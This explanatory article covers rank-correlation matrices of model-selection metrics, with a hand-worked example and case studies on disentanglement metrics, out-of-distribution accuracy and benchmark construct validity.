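# Rank correlation between model-selection metrics as a test of what a benchmark rewards

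## What is a rank-correlation matrix of metrics, and how is it computed?

A rank-correlation matrix of metrics is a table that shows, for every pair of metrics, how similarly the two rank the same group of trained machine-learning models. It can help researchers find a measurement, available during development, that predicts a quantity they can't measure until later. It can also help them check whether a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) ranks models by the property it is named for or by something else. The number in each cell is usually Spearman's ρ, a statistic that the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904. It ranges from −1 when the two rankings are exact reverses to +1 when they are identical, and is near 0 when they are unrelated.

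### Choosing a model without seeing the target

Developers of machine-learning systems usually train several models, varying the architecture, the random seed and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and save copies during training. Choosing one of these candidates is called model selection. Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023), in *Hyperparameter Tuning and Model Evaluation in Causal Effect Estimation*, write it as an optimisation problem in which the developer picks the one of M candidates with the lowest loss on validation data (data held back from training). For metrics where higher is better, the developer picks the candidate with the highest score.

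How well the recipe works depends on the score. Suppose a company trains a classifier on tissue slides from four hospitals. It can hold back some slides from those hospitals and measure accuracy on them. These slides are in-distribution (ID), because they come from the same source as the training data. But the company wants to sell the classifier to a fifth hospital, whose slides are out-of-distribution (OOD) because its scanners and staining habits differ. It cares about accuracy there, which nobody can compute until the hospital's pathologists have labelled some slides. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a test bed for this kind of situation. It compares ten methods that score a model on new data without using labels, and it has 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets, one of which contains tissue slides from different hospitals. One intended use is choosing from a pool of models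 for an unfamiliar environment.

Language-model developers face a similar wait. They pre-train a network on a large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, and they would like to know which pre-trained network is most promising before they pay for post-training. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proposes a score to predict this.

Sometimes the quantity of interest never becomes available. Machlanski and colleagues study models that estimate the effect of a treatment on an individual. A patient either gets the drug or doesn't, so nobody observes both outcomes, and the error of the estimated effect can't be computed on real data. The developer can only measure how well a model predicts the outcomes that did occur. In a toy example, the model that best fits the observed outcomes captures the untreated cases well but misses the trend among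 the treated ones, so it estimates the treatment effect badly. To find out how prediction error relates to error in the estimated effect, Machlanski and colleagues use benchmark datasets that include the missing outcomes. Researchers who relate metrics to a quantity that isn't normally available have to obtain it at least once, after the fact or by simulation, and then hope that the relation carries over to cases where it is missing.

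A metric is any rule that gives each trained model one number, such as validation accuracy or a benchmark score. The target is the held-out quantity that the developer wants a metric to predict, such as accuracy at the fifth hospital. The target also gives each model one number, so it has a row and column in the matrix like any other metric. The researcher computes the correlations across a set of trained models called the model pool.

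The quantity a benchmark is meant to measure is often vaguer than an accuracy. A developer may want the model that reasons best, but no dataset records how well each model truly reasons. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses "construct validity" to mean the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the phenomenon it targets. Its example is GSM8K, which counts exact matches with the right answers to grade-school word problems and is used to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Treating that count as a measure of reasoning requires an argument. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence for construct validity. Only 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others for similar phenomena. A rank-correlation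 matrix is a systematic way to make that comparison.

### Building the matrix

The procedure is short, though several of its steps hide a decision.

1. Fix the model pool. List the n models and keep the list the same for every metric. If some models lack a score on some metric, different cells end up describing different groups of models.
2. Score every model on every metric, including the target if there is one.
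3. Align the signs, so that a higher number always means a better model. Losses and error rates need a minus sign in front.
4. Turn each metric's scores into ranks, with 1 for the best model. Models with equal scores share the average of the places they occupy, so two models tied for third and fourth place both get 3.5.
5. Compute ρ between the two columns of ranks for each pair of metrics.
6. Write the results into a square table with one row and one column per metric. The diagonal is all ones and the two halves mirror each other, so k metrics give k(k − 1)/2 separate coefficients.

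The pool determines whether each observation is, for example, a conversation or a model. *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in language models, reports a Spearman matrix for eight metrics, computed over 2,200 conversations, 200 for each of 11 models. This matrix shows whether conversations that score high on one metric also score high on another. A matrix across models would have n = 11 and could look quite different. Two metrics might be almost unrelated across conversations and still put the 11 models in the same order once the researcher averages each model's scores over its 200 conversations. The correlation across models is the relevant one for choosing a model.

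Researchers have to decide from a metric's definition whether higher or lower values are better before they compute any coefficients, because that choice determines the sign of ρ. In ODP-Bench, for example, one of the ten methods, Meta-Distribution Energy, has a ρ of −0.832 with true accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small images with artificial corruptions. The other nine have coefficients between 0.818 and 0.991 on the same data. Reversing Meta-Distribution Energy would raise the average over all ten from 0.746 to about 0.91. But its ρ is negative on 23 of the 29 datasets and positive on the other six, so a researcher who reversed it wherever ρ was negative would be choosing the direction for each dataset after seeing the result.

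As for ρ itself, it is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, applied to the ranks instead of the scores. When there are no ties it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences over all n models. The 6 looks arbitrary but isn't. Without ties, both columns contain the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the variance of those numbers is (n² − 1)/12. The average of d² equals twice this variance minus twice the covariance of the two columns. Solving for the covariance and dividing by the variance gives the formula. It also gives two useful reference points: Σd² is n(n² − 1)/6 on average when one ranking is a random shuffle of the other, which makes ρ zero, and it is twice that when one ranking reverses the other, which makes ρ equal to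 −1.

Yu and colleagues chose the rank correlation ρ over R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, and they support this choice with scatter plots from their own data. In one plot, R² is 0.912 but ρ is only 0.475. A few models with accuracies below 0.4 lie far from the rest, and a line from them to the main cluster fits well almost regardless of how the models within the cluster are arranged. In another plot, accuracy mostly rises with the score, but along a curve, so R² is 0.475 while ρ is 0.793. The curve doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know which model is better.

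They also show a plot in which accuracy falls as the score rises, with an R² of 0.881 and a ρ of −0.911. I don't count that… 

as a point in favour of ranks, though, because the fault there lies in the squaring, which removes the sign. An unsquared Pearson coefficient would have been about −0.94 and would have shown the reversal just as well.

Some researchers compute both Spearman and Pearson coefficients as a check. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* reports a Spearman's ρ of at least 0.63 between its score and performance after post-training in each of four domains. These values are close to the Pearson coefficients, and the paper interprets this as a sign that outliers do not inflate the result.

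Ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers ρ by the same amount whether their scores differ by a tenth of a point or by ten points, though noise in the scores can easily swap two neighbours that are only a tenth of a point apart.

Kendall's τ (tau), another rank correlation, is the fraction of model pairs that the two metrics put in the same order minus the fraction that they put in opposite orders. Like ρ, it runs from −1 to +1. If there are no ties, a value of 0.5 means that the metrics agree on the order of three quarters of the pairs. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, report both coefficients when they compare the ranking of language models on a full benchmark with the ranking predicted from a small subset of its questions.

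### Six models, worked by hand

Suppose the company with the tissue slides has six models, A to F. The target is accuracy at the fifth hospital. Metric V is accuracy on held-back slides from the four training hospitals, and metric W is the model's average confidence on the fifth hospital's unlabelled slides. The ranks below are invented. The last three columns show the squared rank differences for each pair of metrics.

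| Model | Target | V | W | d², V and target | d², W and target | d², V and W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 25 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 4 | 34 | 46 |

With n = 6, the denominator n(n² − 1) is 6 × 35 = 210. The coefficients follow:

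- ρ(V, target) = 1 − (6 × 4)/210 = 0.89
- ρ(W, target) = 1 − (6 × 34)/210 = 0.03
- ρ(V, W) = 1 − (6 × 46)/210 = −0.31

And the matrix is:

| | Target | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| V | 0.89 | 1.00 | −0.31 |
| W | 0.03 | −0.31 | 1.00 |

Models that do well on slides from the training hospitals also tend to do well at the new one. V swaps the top two models with each other and the bottom two with each other, but orders the middle two correctly. Kendall's τ for the same pair of metrics is 0.73, since 13 of the 15 pairs of models agree. Confidence is useless as a guide to the order of these six models. Its squared rank differences add up to 34, and a random shuffle would give 35 on average. V and W lean slightly towards opposite orders, mostly because of model B, which comes first under V and last under W and contributes 25 of the 46 points in their sum of squared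 rank differences. With only six models, chance alone could easily produce a coefficient of that size.

The company doesn't have the target column when it chooses. The only coefficient it can compute is the −0.31, which shows that its two metrics disagree but not which one to trust.

The shortcut formula assumes no ties, so tied ranks require the longer calculation, Pearson's coefficient on the ranks. *The Post-GCN Decade Revisited* (2026), which compares how different datasets rank the same models for relational learning, keeps exact ranks for only the top three models and gives all the others one shared lower rank. If we apply that rule to W and the target here, with rank 5 for everything below third place, the correct value of ρ is 0.16, while the shortcut formula gives 0.26.

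### Three questions about a cell

A coefficient of 0.89 can be welcome or damning, depending on which two metrics it connects.

Researchers sometimes propose two metrics for the same property, and the rank correlation then shows whether the metrics agree. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tests this for sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a language model's internal activity into separate features that people may be able to interpret. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the field relies on substitute metrics for an autoencoder's quality. On four autoencoders of deliberately different design, these metrics had a pairwise ρ of +0.44. On a set of close variants, which is nearer to what practitioners usually compare, the pairwise ρ was +0.08, and two versions of the same metric that differ only in how many features they may use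 had a ρ of −0.4.

Such low agreement could mean that at least one of the metrics fails to capture quality, or that the autoencoders differ so little that noise determines their order. High agreement would be more encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the metrics capture quality, because they could share a flaw.

A rank correlation can also test whether a metric predicts a target, in which case one of the two columns holds the quantity the researcher wants. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activity generated from 16,384 known features, then checked each metric against how well the autoencoders had recovered those features. One metric, Spurious Correlation Removal, correlated negatively with recovery when its procedure deleted many features at once. Choosing by that metric at that setting would tend to favour the worse autoencoders.

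For ordinary image classifiers, the usual candidate metric is ID validation accuracy. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) measured its ρ with OOD test accuracy across checkpoints saved every 300 steps of a single 5,000-step training run. The correlation varied widely with the model and dataset. Average ρ ranged from 0.01, for a larger vision transformer on photographs from an unfamiliar camera location, to 0.99, for a smaller one on pictures of objects in an unfamiliar style.

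A high correlation can also suggest that a benchmark rewards a property it should not. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require specific output formats, which can themselves be hard for a model to produce. A reasoning benchmark of this kind may partly rank models by their formatting skill, and a high ρ with a pure formatting test would be a reason to suspect this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives a broader example. If scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, correlate no better with scores on another mathematics benchmark than with scores on geography trivia, there is little reason to say that MATH measures anything specifically mathematical. It may just measure general benchmark performance. Measurement theorists treat it as one requirement that a test correlate with other tests of the same property (convergent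 validity), and as a separate requirement that it correlate less with tests of different properties (discriminant validity).

A high ρ is desirable when testing whether two measures of one property agree or whether a metric predicts a target, but undesirable when a benchmark should be independent of the other metric. The calculation is the same in each case, and some cells can be interpreted in more than one way. Liu and colleagues' 0.99 is useful to a developer who must choose a checkpoint by ID accuracy, but a problem for someone who built the OOD test to reward something that ID accuracy misses.

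## What did thousands of trained models show about metrics of disentanglement?

In 2017 and 2018, researchers who train neural networks to represent images proposed six metrics for a property called disentanglement, although they had no agreed definition of it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) then trained more than 12,000 networks for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They used rank correlations to compare the metrics with each other, with scores that need no labels, and with performance on a later task, and to compare the metrics across datasets.

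Researchers who study disentanglement assume that a few factors of variation determine what an image shows. In dSprites, a dataset of simple black-and-white pictures, the factors are a shape's type, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. A network turns each picture into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and each place in the list is a dimension. The representation is disentangled if each factor has its own part of the list, so that moving the shape to the left changes only one dimension. Researchers hoped such representations would be easier for people to interpret and would let other models learn from fewer examples.

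The leading methods in 2019 were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a representation and a decoder is trained to rebuild the image from it. Each variant changes the training loss to push the representation's dimensions towards statistical independence, and a setting called the regularisation strength controls how strong that push is. Training doesn't use the true factors.

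### Six metrics, two notions

All six metrics compare the representation with the true factors, so they only work on datasets that include a record of those factors. Two of the metrics share their names with training methods.

| Metric | Procedure | Low when |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Fix one factor in pairs of images, vary the rest, and have a linear classifier guess the fixed factor from the average differences between representations | one dimension carries several factors |
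| FactorVAE | Fix one factor in a batch of images and guess it from the dimension that varies least | one dimension carries several factors |
| DCI Disentanglement | Fit decision trees that predict each factor, then check whether each dimension matters for only one | one dimension carries several factors |
| Modularity | Check whether each dimension shares information with only one factor | one dimension carries several factors |
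| MIG (Mutual Information Gap) | For each factor, subtract the information in the second most informative dimension from that in the most informative one, and divide by the factor's entropy | one factor sits in several dimensions |
| SAP (Separated Attribute Predictability) | For each factor, compare how well the best and second-best single dimensions predict it | one factor sits in several dimensions |

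The last column follows a distinction in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version of the study. A representation can fully satisfy one of the two notions without satisfying the other. If a single dimension records both shape and colour perfectly and no other dimension records either, MIG is perfect for both factors, but DCI Disentanglement is low. If two dimensions each record only horizontal position, they don't lower DCI Disentanglement, but the gap that MIG measures for that factor is zero.

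### The model pool

Locatello and colleagues took six VAE variants, gave each one six regularisation strengths, and trained every combination from 50 random seeds on seven datasets. That makes 12,600 models, or 1,800 per dataset. They used the same architecture and optimiser and ten latent dimensions throughout, and chose the regularisation strengths in advance. Four datasets already existed (dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D). The other three are versions of dSprites with random colours, a noisy background, or a patch of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape.

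On average, the seed accounts for 41% of the variance in a disentanglement score, and a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Method alone accounts for 37%, and method and strength together account for 59%. These shares vary widely: for the BetaVAE score, method and strength account for 93% of the variance on the *Scream* version of dSprites but only 4% on Cars3D.

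### Do the metrics agree?

Comparing six metrics in pairs gives 15 rank correlation coefficients per dataset. Locatello and colleagues found that all the metrics except Modularity correlate strongly with each other on dSprites and on its coloured and *Scream* versions, and mildly on the other four datasets. The correlations are especially strong between BetaVAE and FactorVAE, and between MIG and DCI Disentanglement.

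Metrics may agree strongly on a dataset because some models there are obviously bad. One of the six methods, AnnealedVAE, does poorly on the *Scream* dataset, and any two metrics that rank its 300 models near the bottom will correlate, even if they disagree about the rest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the choice of method also accounts for much of the variance on SmallNORB (58% to 71%, depending on the metric), yet the correlations there are only mild.

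In the journal version, Locatello and colleagues warn that positively correlated metrics don't necessarily measure the same notion. They illustrate this with two models trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled when one varies each dimension in turn and inspects the resulting pictures. The first model has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI Disentanglement of 0.77, while the second has 0.33 and 0.94. The two metrics rank these models in opposite orders, although they are one of the most strongly correlated pairs in the matrix.

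To find out where the agreement comes from, they separated MIG, Modularity, SAP and DCI Disentanglement into steps. Each of these four metrics first fills in a table of how strongly each dimension relates to each factor, then reduces the table to one number. The second step contains most of the metric's notion of disentanglement, while the first is a matter of statistical technique. MIG and Modularity fill in the table using mutual information, DCI Disentanglement uses decision trees, and SAP uses a linear classifier.

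Locatello and colleagues applied every version of the second step to every version of the table. When the table was the same, MIG and SAP always correlated strongly with each other and less strongly with DCI Disentanglement, as one would expect from their definitions. In the original matrix, MIG had correlated more strongly with DCI Disentanglement than with SAP because SAP's classifier fills its table with many small values that the other two techniques don't produce. Locatello and colleagues suspect that these values come from spurious correlations and optimisation problems. The relative sizes of the original correlations therefore partly reflected how the metrics estimate their inputs, and this obscured which metrics share a notion of disentanglement.

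The agreement between metrics also depends on what kinds of model are in the pool. Locatello and colleagues found that their models tended either to give each factor its own dimension or to mix many factors across many dimensions. They were less likely to spread one factor over several dimensions. Metrics built on either notion of disentanglement reward the first kind of model and penalise the second, so they will rank such a pool similarly. Their rankings would differ more if the pool were full of models that record horizontal position in two dimensions.

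The matrix can also understate how similar two metrics' requirements are. The 2020 study includes a seventh metric, the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS), which tests whether a dimension stays constant when the factors it isn't supposed to represent change. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE metrics test whether something in the representation stays constant when one factor does. If the factors are independent, the two requirements are equivalent in theory, yet IRS didn't correlate strongly with either metric. Locatello and colleagues attribute this to how IRS is computed. Random error in the scores probably doesn't explain these disagreements, because running each metric twice on 10,000 examples gave similar rankings. The rankings were much less stable with 100 examples.

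### Choosing a model without the labels

The methods are most useful when nobody knows the true factors, because a developer who knew them could use them in training. None of these metrics can be computed without the true factors, so the second use of rank correlation was to look for a substitute that doesn't need labels.

A theorem in the 2019 paper gives reason for pessimism. If two independent factors, a and b, both follow a standard normal distribution, then u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, but each depends on both a and b. A representation that separates a from b therefore mixes u with v, and the images alone can't show which pair generated them. Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many such remixings exist for any two or more independent factors with a probability density. They prove this by converting each factor to a normal variable,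 rotating the variables so that they all mix, and converting back.

Therefore, no score computed from the images and the model alone can track disentanglement on every possible dataset, because it would have the same value whichever pair of factors was the true one. But real data and architectures have extra structure, so a label-free score could still work in practice. Locatello and colleagues tried several: the error in the rebuilt image, the distance between the representation's distribution and the assumed one, the VAE's training objective, and the total correlation, which measures how much the dimensions depend on each other. Some of these correlated with some disentanglement metrics on some datasets, but not in a pattern that a developer could rely on.

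Total correlation failed as a guide to disentanglement even though several of the methods try to reduce it. They largely succeed for the values that the encoder samples during training. But researchers normally use the average of the encoder's output as the representation, and the total correlation of these averages generally rose with the regularisation strength. Computing the score on the averages instead of the samples didn't make it a better guide.

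When labels are missing, researchers can build artificial data with known features, as Chanin did for sparse autoencoders. They can also find good settings on a labelled dataset and reuse them elsewhere. The third use of rank correlation tested this second approach by comparing scores on one dataset with scores on another. Each network is trained on one dataset, so only the choice of method and strength can carry over. Locatello and colleagues found a strong and consistent correlation between dSprites and its coloured version, but no comparable correlation between other datasets.

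They also tested whether reusing settings helps. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew a seed, a metric and a dataset at random and found the setting with the highest score. They then took an already trained model with that setting and a random seed, and checked whether it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model, using either the same metric and dataset or new ones. The 2020 study repeated the test with IRS and an eighth dataset, MPI3D, which shows a robotic arm. Results from the 2020 study are in brackets.

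| | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% (81.9%) | 59.3% (59.6%) |
| New metric | 62.6% (62.1%) | 54.9% (52.7%) |

Picking at random would succeed about 50% of the time, or slightly more because ties count as successes. In the top left cell only the seed changes. If the setting fully determined the score, the best setting would never lose, so bad luck with the seed explains most of the 19-point shortfall from 100%. Changing the metric lowers the success rate by another 18 points, almost as much as the 21 points for changing the dataset. Modularity presumably accounts for part of that 18-point drop, since it was among the metrics drawn. Even so, a developer who saw only the strong correlations on dSprites might have expected the choice of metric to matter much less. Selection regret (the best available model's target score minus the chosen model's) would measure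 how much worse the losing choices were, which the percentages don't show.

### Is a high score good for anything?

The fourth use of rank correlation was to compare disentanglement with downstream accuracy, the accuracy of a second model that takes the representation as its input. The second model, either logistic regression or boosted decision trees, had to recover the true factors. All the metrics except Modularity correlated with accuracy on the four versions of dSprites, and to some degree on Shapes3D. The correlation was weaker or absent on the other datasets.

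Locatello and colleagues were unsure how to interpret the positive results, because some of the metrics may partly measure how informative a representation is, meaning how much it reveals about the factors regardless of how that information is arranged. Suppose one dimension contains 30% of the information about shape and no other dimension contains any. Nothing is entangled, but shape contributes only 0.3 to MIG's average instead of 1. The downstream model will also struggle to recover shape, because most of the information is missing. Across many models, differences in informativeness could then make MIG and accuracy rise together even if the arrangement of the information had no effect on accuracy.

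Modularity, by contrast, divides by the dimension's largest share of information, so a dimension with only a faint trace of one factor gets a perfect score. This may partly explain why Modularity correlated neither with the other metrics nor with downstream accuracy. If so, the other five metrics may agree partly because they all reward informativeness. But the decomposition in the 2020 study suggests that estimation may matter more, because Modularity's correlation with the other metrics varied greatly with the technique used to fill in the table. A partial correlation, which holds a third metric fixed, would be one way to separate informativeness from arrangement.

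Researchers had also claimed that disentangled representations let a model learn from fewer examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues divided each model's downstream accuracy after 100 training examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably go with higher ratios. The ratio is also flawed, because a model can score high by doing almost as poorly with 10,000 examples as with 100, as some AnnealedVAE models did on the *Scream* dataset.

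*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used a harder task and reported a more favourable result. Two of its four authors had also worked on the earlier study. They used images from dSprites and Shapes3D to build puzzles similar to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid with the last panel missing and six candidate answers. One to three factors stay constant along each row, and the solver must work out which ones and choose the panel that fits.

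The researchers trained 360 representations, 180 per dataset, and then ten reasoning networks on each, 3,600 in total. At seven points during training, they computed Spearman's ρ between each metric and the average accuracy of the ten networks. For the first 20,000 steps, BetaVAE and FactorVAE correlated strongly with accuracy, DCI Disentanglement slightly less, and MIG and SAP fairly weakly. The metrics that did best mostly measure whether each dimension carries only one factor. By 100,000 steps, none of the disentanglement metrics correlated strongly with accuracy, and image reconstruction error had become a much better predictor.

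Van Steenkiste and colleagues conclude that disentangled representations help a network learn from fewer examples, but that a network can cope with entangled representations if it has enough examples. "Fewer" is relative, since each step uses 32 new puzzles, which adds up to 640,000 puzzles after 20,000 steps and 3.2 million after 100,000. The correlations fade as training continues, so a metric's ρ with downstream accuracy depends on when accuracy is measured, even for a fixed pool and task. A researcher who measured accuracy only at the end of training would have concluded that disentanglement hardly matters.

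The study offers some evidence against informativeness as the explanation. The decoder could reconstruct the images well from most of the representations, so most of the information was there. Van Steenkiste and colleagues also split the reasoning networks into two halves by final accuracy. The FactorVAE score remained strongly correlated with early accuracy in both halves, whereas low reconstruction error seemed to help only in the less accurate half. But good reconstruction shows only that the decoder can extract the information. A simpler model might be able to extract it more easily from some representations than from others, and some disentanglement metrics may measure that difference.

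### Repaired and re-derived metrics

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) later described two ways an entangled model can get a high score.

Most metrics match each factor to its most informative dimension separately, so two factors can end up with the same dimension. Suppose the images show squares and circles, each either blue or yellow. A model's first dimension is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and either value with equal probability for the other two combinations, so it predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy. The second dimension is pure noise. If the second dimension is changed to predict shape with 70% accuracy, the model comes closer to having one dimension for each factor, but MIG, SAP and DCI Disentanglement all fall. MIG falls because the second dimension now carries more information about shape, which narrows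 the gap between the two dimensions.

The other flaw is that many metrics examine one dimension at a time. A factor could depend on whether two dimensions have equal values. Neither dimension alone would then reveal anything about the factor, but the two together would reveal it completely.

Mahon and colleagues propose two replacement metrics. Both first match each factor to its own dimension, choosing all the matches together to maximise total mutual information. Single-neuron classification then measures how accurately the matched dimension alone identifies its factor, corrected for guessing. Neuron knockout measures how much accuracy a small neural network loses when it can use every dimension except the matched one. For β-VAE on Shapes3D, a network with access to all dimensions identified the factors with 99.8% accuracy. The average single-neuron score was 19.9%, and removing the matched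 dimension lowered accuracy by only 8 points, so most of the information must have been spread over several dimensions.

They then tested whether all the metrics tracked a model's ability to recognise new combinations of familiar features. They left out one combination of shape and size during training and checked whether a classifier could identify both from the representation. Most models failed. β-VAE's accuracy on Shapes3D, corrected for guessing, was 99.85% on a random test set and 14.75% on the missing combinations. On dSprites and MPI3D, no model got more than 2.5% of the missing combinations right. The Pearson correlations between the metrics and this accuracy are below.

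| Metric | Shapes3D only | All three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron classification | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| DCI Completeness | 0.819 | 0.414 |
| MIG | 0.800 | 0.571 |
| DCI Informativeness | 0.740 | 0.535 |
| SAP | 0.726 | 0.311 |
| Neuron knockout | 0.710 | 0.716 |
| IRS | 0.668 | 0.106 |
| DCI Disentanglement | 0.472 | 0.457 |

DCI Disentanglement has two companion metrics. DCI Completeness is low when several dimensions encode the same factor, and DCI Informativeness measures how well one can predict the factors from the whole representation.

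Single-neuron classification comes first in both columns, but its lead depends heavily on pooling the datasets. On Shapes3D, the only dataset where the models differ much in accuracy, it is just 0.03 ahead of DCI Completeness, and the comparison involves only six kinds of model. Rank correlations for the new metrics are similar. Using the published averages over all factors on Shapes3D, ρ with accuracy on new combinations is 0.94 for single-neuron classification and 0.60 for neuron knockout, which could be chance with six models. It also matters that the same researchers designed the winning metric and the task.

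These results also leave open whether informativeness is driving the correlations. On Shapes3D, DCI Informativeness predicts the target better than DCI Disentanglement does, as we would expect if it were. But a network with access to every dimension recovered the factors least accurately from the two models that did best on new combinations.

The choice of target matters here too. Montero and colleagues reported in 2020 that disentanglement was unrelated to performance on new combinations, which they measured by how closely the decoder's picture matched the original, pixel by pixel. Mahon and colleagues object that this measure depends on the decoder as well as the representation, and that pixel error is a poor measure of image quality. They also point out that Montero and colleagues tested only two models and one metric.

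*Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) derives metrics from logical definitions of the properties. It defines informativeness and modularity separately, which avoids mixing them by accident. A representation is informative if different factor values always give different representations. It is modular if each part of the representation depends only on its own factor. The paper turns such a definition into a number by replacing "equals" with a distance, "and" with addition, "for all" with a sum, mean or maximum, and "there exists" with the smallest achievable value.

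One of their examples has two factors that can each be 0 or 1. The pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) get the representations (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and (7,8). This isn't modular, because each number changes with both factors. The closest modular representation uses 2 or 6 for the first number and 4 or 6 for the second. It always differs from the original by 1 in the first number and 2 in the second, so the distance from modularity is 3 if one uses absolute differences and takes the mean.

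Zhang and Sugiyama prove that a representation with a distance of zero has the property in question. But model selection usually involves comparing imperfect models, and the proof doesn't determine how to rank them. A metric that uses the maximum error can rank a model with small errors everywhere above a model with one large error, while a metric that uses the mean may rank them the other way round. Two metrics derived from the same definition can therefore rank the same models differently.

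## Which validation metrics predict performance on data from a new source?

Disentanglement researchers had no agreed target to check their metrics against. Metrics for image classifiers are easier to check, because the target is accuracy on the new data, which researchers can measure afterwards if they collect labels.

Wenzel and colleagues (2022) ran this check on more than 31,000 networks in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They started with nine networks of different designs, already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They then fine-tuned these networks (trained them further) on 36 smaller datasets, varying the learning rate, the length of training, how they altered the training images, the number of examples, and whether they updated the whole network or only its last layer.

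The 36 datasets belong to ten tasks, and datasets within a task have the same classes but different images. OfficeHome, for example, shows the same kinds of objects in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. For a network fine-tuned on the clip art, clip art is in-distribution (ID) and the other three datasets are out-of-distribution (OOD). The ten tasks give 172 such pairs of an ID and an OOD dataset.

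Wenzel and colleagues computed six metrics for each network:

- classification error;
- negative log-likelihood, which punishes confident mistakes heavily;
- expected calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right;
- classification error after an adversarial attack, which changes each image slightly in order to fool the network, at two strengths (two metrics);
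- demographic disparity, which here has nothing to do with people: an algorithm splits the images into two groups that the network seems to treat differently, and the metric measures how different its predictions are.

They computed all six metrics on ID and OOD test images. They also computed all but the adversarial metrics on copies of the ID images, artificially corrupted in 17 ways at five severities, and recorded each original network's accuracy on ImageNet. Where a task had further OOD datasets, they also averaged the metrics over those and called the result held-out OOD performance.

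### The averaged matrix

If networks from all dataset pairs were pooled, ID and OOD error could correlate strongly even if ID error didn't predict OOD error within any pair, because both errors tend to be low on easy pairs and high on hard ones. Wenzel and colleagues therefore computed Spearman's ρ separately for each pair, across all designs and training settings, and averaged the 172 coefficients with equal weight.

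The weighting matters a lot because 90 of the 172 pairs come from one task, SVIRO, which consists of computer-generated pictures of the interiors of ten car models. Those pairs would make up more than half of an unweighted average. In the weighted average, each of the four tasks with only one pair counts as much as SVIRO, and together those four pairs make up 40% of the average.

These are the main cells of the averaged matrix:

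| | ID error | Error on corrupted ID images | OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID error | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Error on corrupted ID images | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| OOD error | 0.49 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The best predictor of out-of-distribution (OOD) error was error on held-out OOD datasets, though only six of the ten tasks had any. Among the metrics that need only one dataset, in-distribution (ID) error was the best predictor. Log-likelihood and adversarial error on ID data were weaker, and ID calibration and demographic disparity were not predictive on average. ID calibration also predicted OOD calibration poorly, which is a problem for developers who calibrate their systems on ID data alone.

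### What ID accuracy leaves unexplained

Error on corrupted images has a ρ of 0.44, close to the 0.49 for ID error, but the two errors also correlate with each other. Testing on corrupted images might therefore give a developer no information beyond what ID error already provides. Wenzel and colleagues tested this in a second step.

For each dataset pair, they fitted a straight line that predicts OOD performance from ID performance. Suppose the line predicts 60% OOD accuracy for networks with 90% ID accuracy, and one such network gets 66%. The extra 6 points are its residual. A metric that adds information beyond ID accuracy should tend to favour networks with positive residuals, so they computed the rank correlation between each metric and the residuals, and averaged the correlations over dataset pairs as before.

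For error on corrupted images, the score fell from 0.44 to 0.01. Adversarial error and log-likelihood also added little or nothing. Held-out OOD error and the original network's accuracy on ImageNet still carried information. ImageNet accuracy is a crude metric here because the pool has only nine original networks, so it has at most nine different values. It can't distinguish between two fine-tuned versions of the same network, but it seems to help in choosing which network to start from. Robustness on altered versions of ImageNet added little to plain ImageNet accuracy.

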